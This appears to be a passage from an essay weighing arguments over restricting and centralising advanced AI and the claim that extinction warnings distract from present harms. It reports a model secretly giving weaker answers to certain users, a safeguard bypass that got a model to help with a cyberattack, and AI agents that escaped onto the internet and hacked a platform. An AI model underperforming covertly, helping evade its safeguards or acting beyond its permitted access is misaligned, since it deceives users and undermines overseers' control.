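Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Konwinski still objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work with the best models and what research those people may do. The early internet could also have become a closed system controlled by a few telecom and computing companies, but its designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on.

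Konwinski's best example is Fable 5, which Anthropic had set to give weaker answers to people who asked for help building advanced AI, without telling them when this happened. Developers and researchers were furious, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that users would be notified. Konwinski objected mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

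This restriction is harder to defend than the one on hacking because it directly hinders Anthropic's competitors. A company that feared runaway AI progress could have an honest reason for the restriction, but applying it secretly made it worse. Someone who gets a poor answer will probably blame the model or the question, much as claimants in the invented benefits ministry did not know that software had misfiled their letters. People could object to the practice because Anthropic had described it in its system card, the technical report that came with the model.

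Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers and the best available models. Its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but researchers could work on advanced AI without joining one of them. They could also check a company's claims about how dangerous its model is, which currently requires the company's permission.

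A commons would still need somebody to share out the computers, and if its researchers built something like Mythos, they would face the same choice Anthropic faced. That choice might be easier to challenge if a public body made it under published rules. Publishing a model's weights would remove the need for a gatekeeper, but nobody could then withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

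In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on restriction, which they call nonproliferation. It works only if nearly every capable developer complies, and more developers become capable as training gets cheaper. Restriction also makes society depend on a few companies, so one company's mistake can affect everybody. They would put more effort into resilience, which means helping society withstand attacks and recover, whoever has the AI.

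Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably separate good uses from bad ones, because it rarely has the context. A persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud. The model that writes it can't distinguish the two, but an email provider can detect that the same message went to 50,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model.

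The dispute over Fable 5 supports their point. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards, and that this led to the government's order in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique, as the company understood it, was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Defenders make that request every day, so a model that refused it would be safer from attackers but much less useful to defenders.

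Resilience works well for software because a repair can reach millions of computers in a day. It is less convincing as a defence against biological weapons, since a new vaccine takes months to develop and people have to agree to take it. The case for restricting a dangerous capability is therefore stronger in biology, even if the restriction only delays its spread.

Project Glasswing also combined the two approaches, because Anthropic restricted the model in order to strengthen everybody's software. This suggests that making early access conditional on fixing software other people use could limit the entrenchment. Anthropic did some of this. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the start and in August set aside another $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers of free software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude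 Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes the scanning product for business customers that came with it.

### When a government can turn a model off

The US government's order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). To get the order lifted, the company tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

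A government can use this kind of control to stop a dangerous release, but it could also use it to keep the best AI for its own agencies and deny it to journalists or opposition parties. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even if that dispute was unrelated to the order in June, it shows that a government may want something besides safety from an AI company. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might therefore entrench the companies less than the state that can give them orders.

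Anthropic objected publicly and access came back within three weeks, so there was still some check on the government. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would give outsiders something to challenge, whereas the letter Anthropic received contained no details of the security concern.

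### Whether one project would be safer than several

Some people think centralising AI further would make the world safer. Companies that race each other have a reason to skip safety tests, and a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might go to war to prevent it. A single project could stop to fix a problem without being overtaken.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disastrous accident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%, compared with 2% for a single developer. But whoever ran the single project might abuse it. If merging the projects raised the chance of disastrous abuse from 1% to 10%, the total risk of disaster would rise slightly, from 10.5% to 11.8%. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for centralising depends on how well anyone could restrain the project's leaders.

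Merging American companies also wouldn't end the race with China, and might intensify it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this point in a 2024 Forethought essay on whether the West should have a single AI project, though they worried more that such a project would concentrate power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to monopolise advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Restricting access can also create competitors. After the order against Anthropic, *Fable's Return and Fallout* observed that countries cut off from American models have a strong incentive to build their own.

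An international project would resolve most of these objections if the major powers joined and trusted it. But a dictator who seized control of it would have no foreign rivals.

### Whether safety rules would protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, warn that licences, computing thresholds and costly paperwork could favour established AI companies over small developers and open-source projects. For example, a $10 million safety audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all of it for one that earns $10 million.

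Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that this depends on how officials write the rules, but they don't measure whether it happens. One of their examples seems to point the other way. In 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to report to the government, but only about models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Such a rule burdens the largest developers and spares a start-up with a small model. It could still protect incumbents from anyone trying to catch up with them, though a company that can afford that much computing power can probably also afford to file the reports.

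The companies' behaviour doesn't clearly fit regulatory capture either. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI companies have successfully presented regulation as a barrier to innovation. A company could want strict rules for its rivals and lax ones for itself, so lobbying against regulation doesn't rule out capture. But if the largest companies mostly fight new rules, the absence of rules may protect them more than licences would.

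### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with the heads of several AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal Nature soon urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Critics have since developed this objection in several ways. Reconstructed from three of their texts, the argument goes like this:

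1. The public, politicians and funders have limited attention and money.
2. Warnings of extinction take some of both away from the harm AI does now.
3. That harm therefore gets worse.
4. AI companies benefit, because they face less pressure to change and gain influence over the rules for future AI.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of the research and teaching group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the statement. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most of the signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off. They also argued that people who misuse AI would be dangerous long before AI could act alone. In their view, the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to gain power and wealth from AI, and the rules those leaders proposed would help them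 do so.

Their point about urgency is less convincing since July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. This was both a present harm and a small loss of control. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents turned an ordinary corporate security failure into a story about unpredictable AI. That is a fair complaint about how people described the incident, but a failure of control could be OpenAI's responsibility and also a warning about more capable agents.

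In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise the reasoning behind the warnings. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns on how algorithms affect people's rights. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If the future could contain a million billion people, a policy that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average. By that measure, no reform of disability benefits could do as much good. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

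This is a good objection to some longtermists, but the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. A policy that reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people alive now. Loi and colleagues would still question the basis for the one-percentage-point estimate, with good reason.

Luccioni and LaCroix compare fear of AI to a moral panic, in which the public greatly overestimates the threat from some person or group. Politicians and newspapers have usually directed such panics at people with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the warnings about AI come mainly from the executives and investors who build it, because a product that could destroy civilisation sounds extremely powerful and therefore valuable. Fear of a single all-powerful "AI" also makes it harder to see the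 people who choose where to build a data centre or whose work to use for training.

### The reply from the statement's organisers

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, answered the critics in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most of the signatories, including themselves, were academics who didn't work for the industry, which counts against the theory that the warnings are mainly corporate marketing.

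Brauner and Chan argue mainly that present harms and future catastrophes share causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. An American health system, for example, used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, and because the system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Another cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority used risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed many into poverty. Brauner and Chan recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

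Because the two kinds of problem share causes, these measures would help with both. An independent auditor could have found the benefits ministry's faulty form, and a country with such auditors would be better prepared for more dangerous systems. This reduces the conflict between work on the two kinds of problem but doesn't remove it. An agency with ten inspectors still has to decide where to send them, and someone who tests whether models can help people make biological weapons may be no good at reading claimants' complaints. Brauner and Chan accept that the work sometimes differs.

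### What the headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

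Participants then rated various outcomes. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The third experiment repeated the measures from the first two.

| What participants rated | Change in first or second experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
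| How likely immediate harm is (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious immediate harm would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two changes in the top row and the rise of 0.18 were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Across all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

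This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased or badly designed software. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. People in the experiments could also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

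Warnings of extinction may do little to distract the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk haven't produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the distraction argument must apply mainly to politicians, funders and journalists.

### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

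Politicians noticed the warnings of catastrophe. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with wider social harms. This is some evidence that catastrophe took up time on an official agenda, though a summit of many governments is also a natural place to discuss global dangers. The British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

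President Biden's order, signed two days before the summit, is evidence on the other side. Besides its reporting rule for large models, it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. By November 2026 many governments were also responding to data centres' use of electricity and water. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that had paused construction of data centres, and they call opposition to the largest ones one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections. Governments took up these problems despite three years of talk about extinction. They might have done so faster without that talk, but nobody can observe that.

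Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. That money distracted from work on AI's present harms only if it would otherwise have gone there. Open Philanthropy also paid for malaria prevention, so the money might have gone to that instead. Some funders of work on present harms gave more after the statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. A few grants can't show what funders as a whole did, and some may have been in preparation before the warnings became prominent.

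Loi and colleagues also trace influence through people. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is evidence of access, but not that Katz changed what Heinrich did. Heinrich's 2023 bill, the CREATE AI Act, would have given university researchers access to computing power and data, which is close to what Konwinski wants.

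The evidence on news coverage is the weakest. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines in which alarmist coverage often followed existential-risk themes, but that doesn't show what editors would have printed instead. An experiment like the one with 48 American news outlets could test this better. If some outlets published stories about extinction in randomly chosen weeks, researchers could check whether stories about benefits software or data centres became rarer.

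### Who gains from a warning

It is easy to allege selfish motives on every side of these disputes. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, some observers suspected it of trying to convince the market that it had the most powerful technology. It released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that timing also looks convenient. But if withholding and releasing both count as proof of greed, the accusation is impossible to disprove. Wolfinger made the same complaint about the Baltimore study.

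Amazon is an even better example. Its researchers found the technique that led to the suspension of Fable 5, and it develops competing models. But it has also invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so the suspension cost it money. Someone who judged motives only by interests could argue persuasively either that Amazon wanted the suspension or that it dreaded it.

The critics have interests too. AlgorithmWatch asks for more attention to the kind of work it does, and Konwinski would probably find it easier to build companies if more people could use the best models. That is no reason to dismiss their arguments, or those of safety researchers whose funding depends on people taking catastrophe seriously. How people act when their stated aim conflicts with their interests is more informative. Anthropic's refusal to drop its safeguards for the Pentagon lost it military customers,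 which suggests that it meant at least some of what it had said. Its secret limits on helping people build advanced AI did it very little harm until somebody read the system card.
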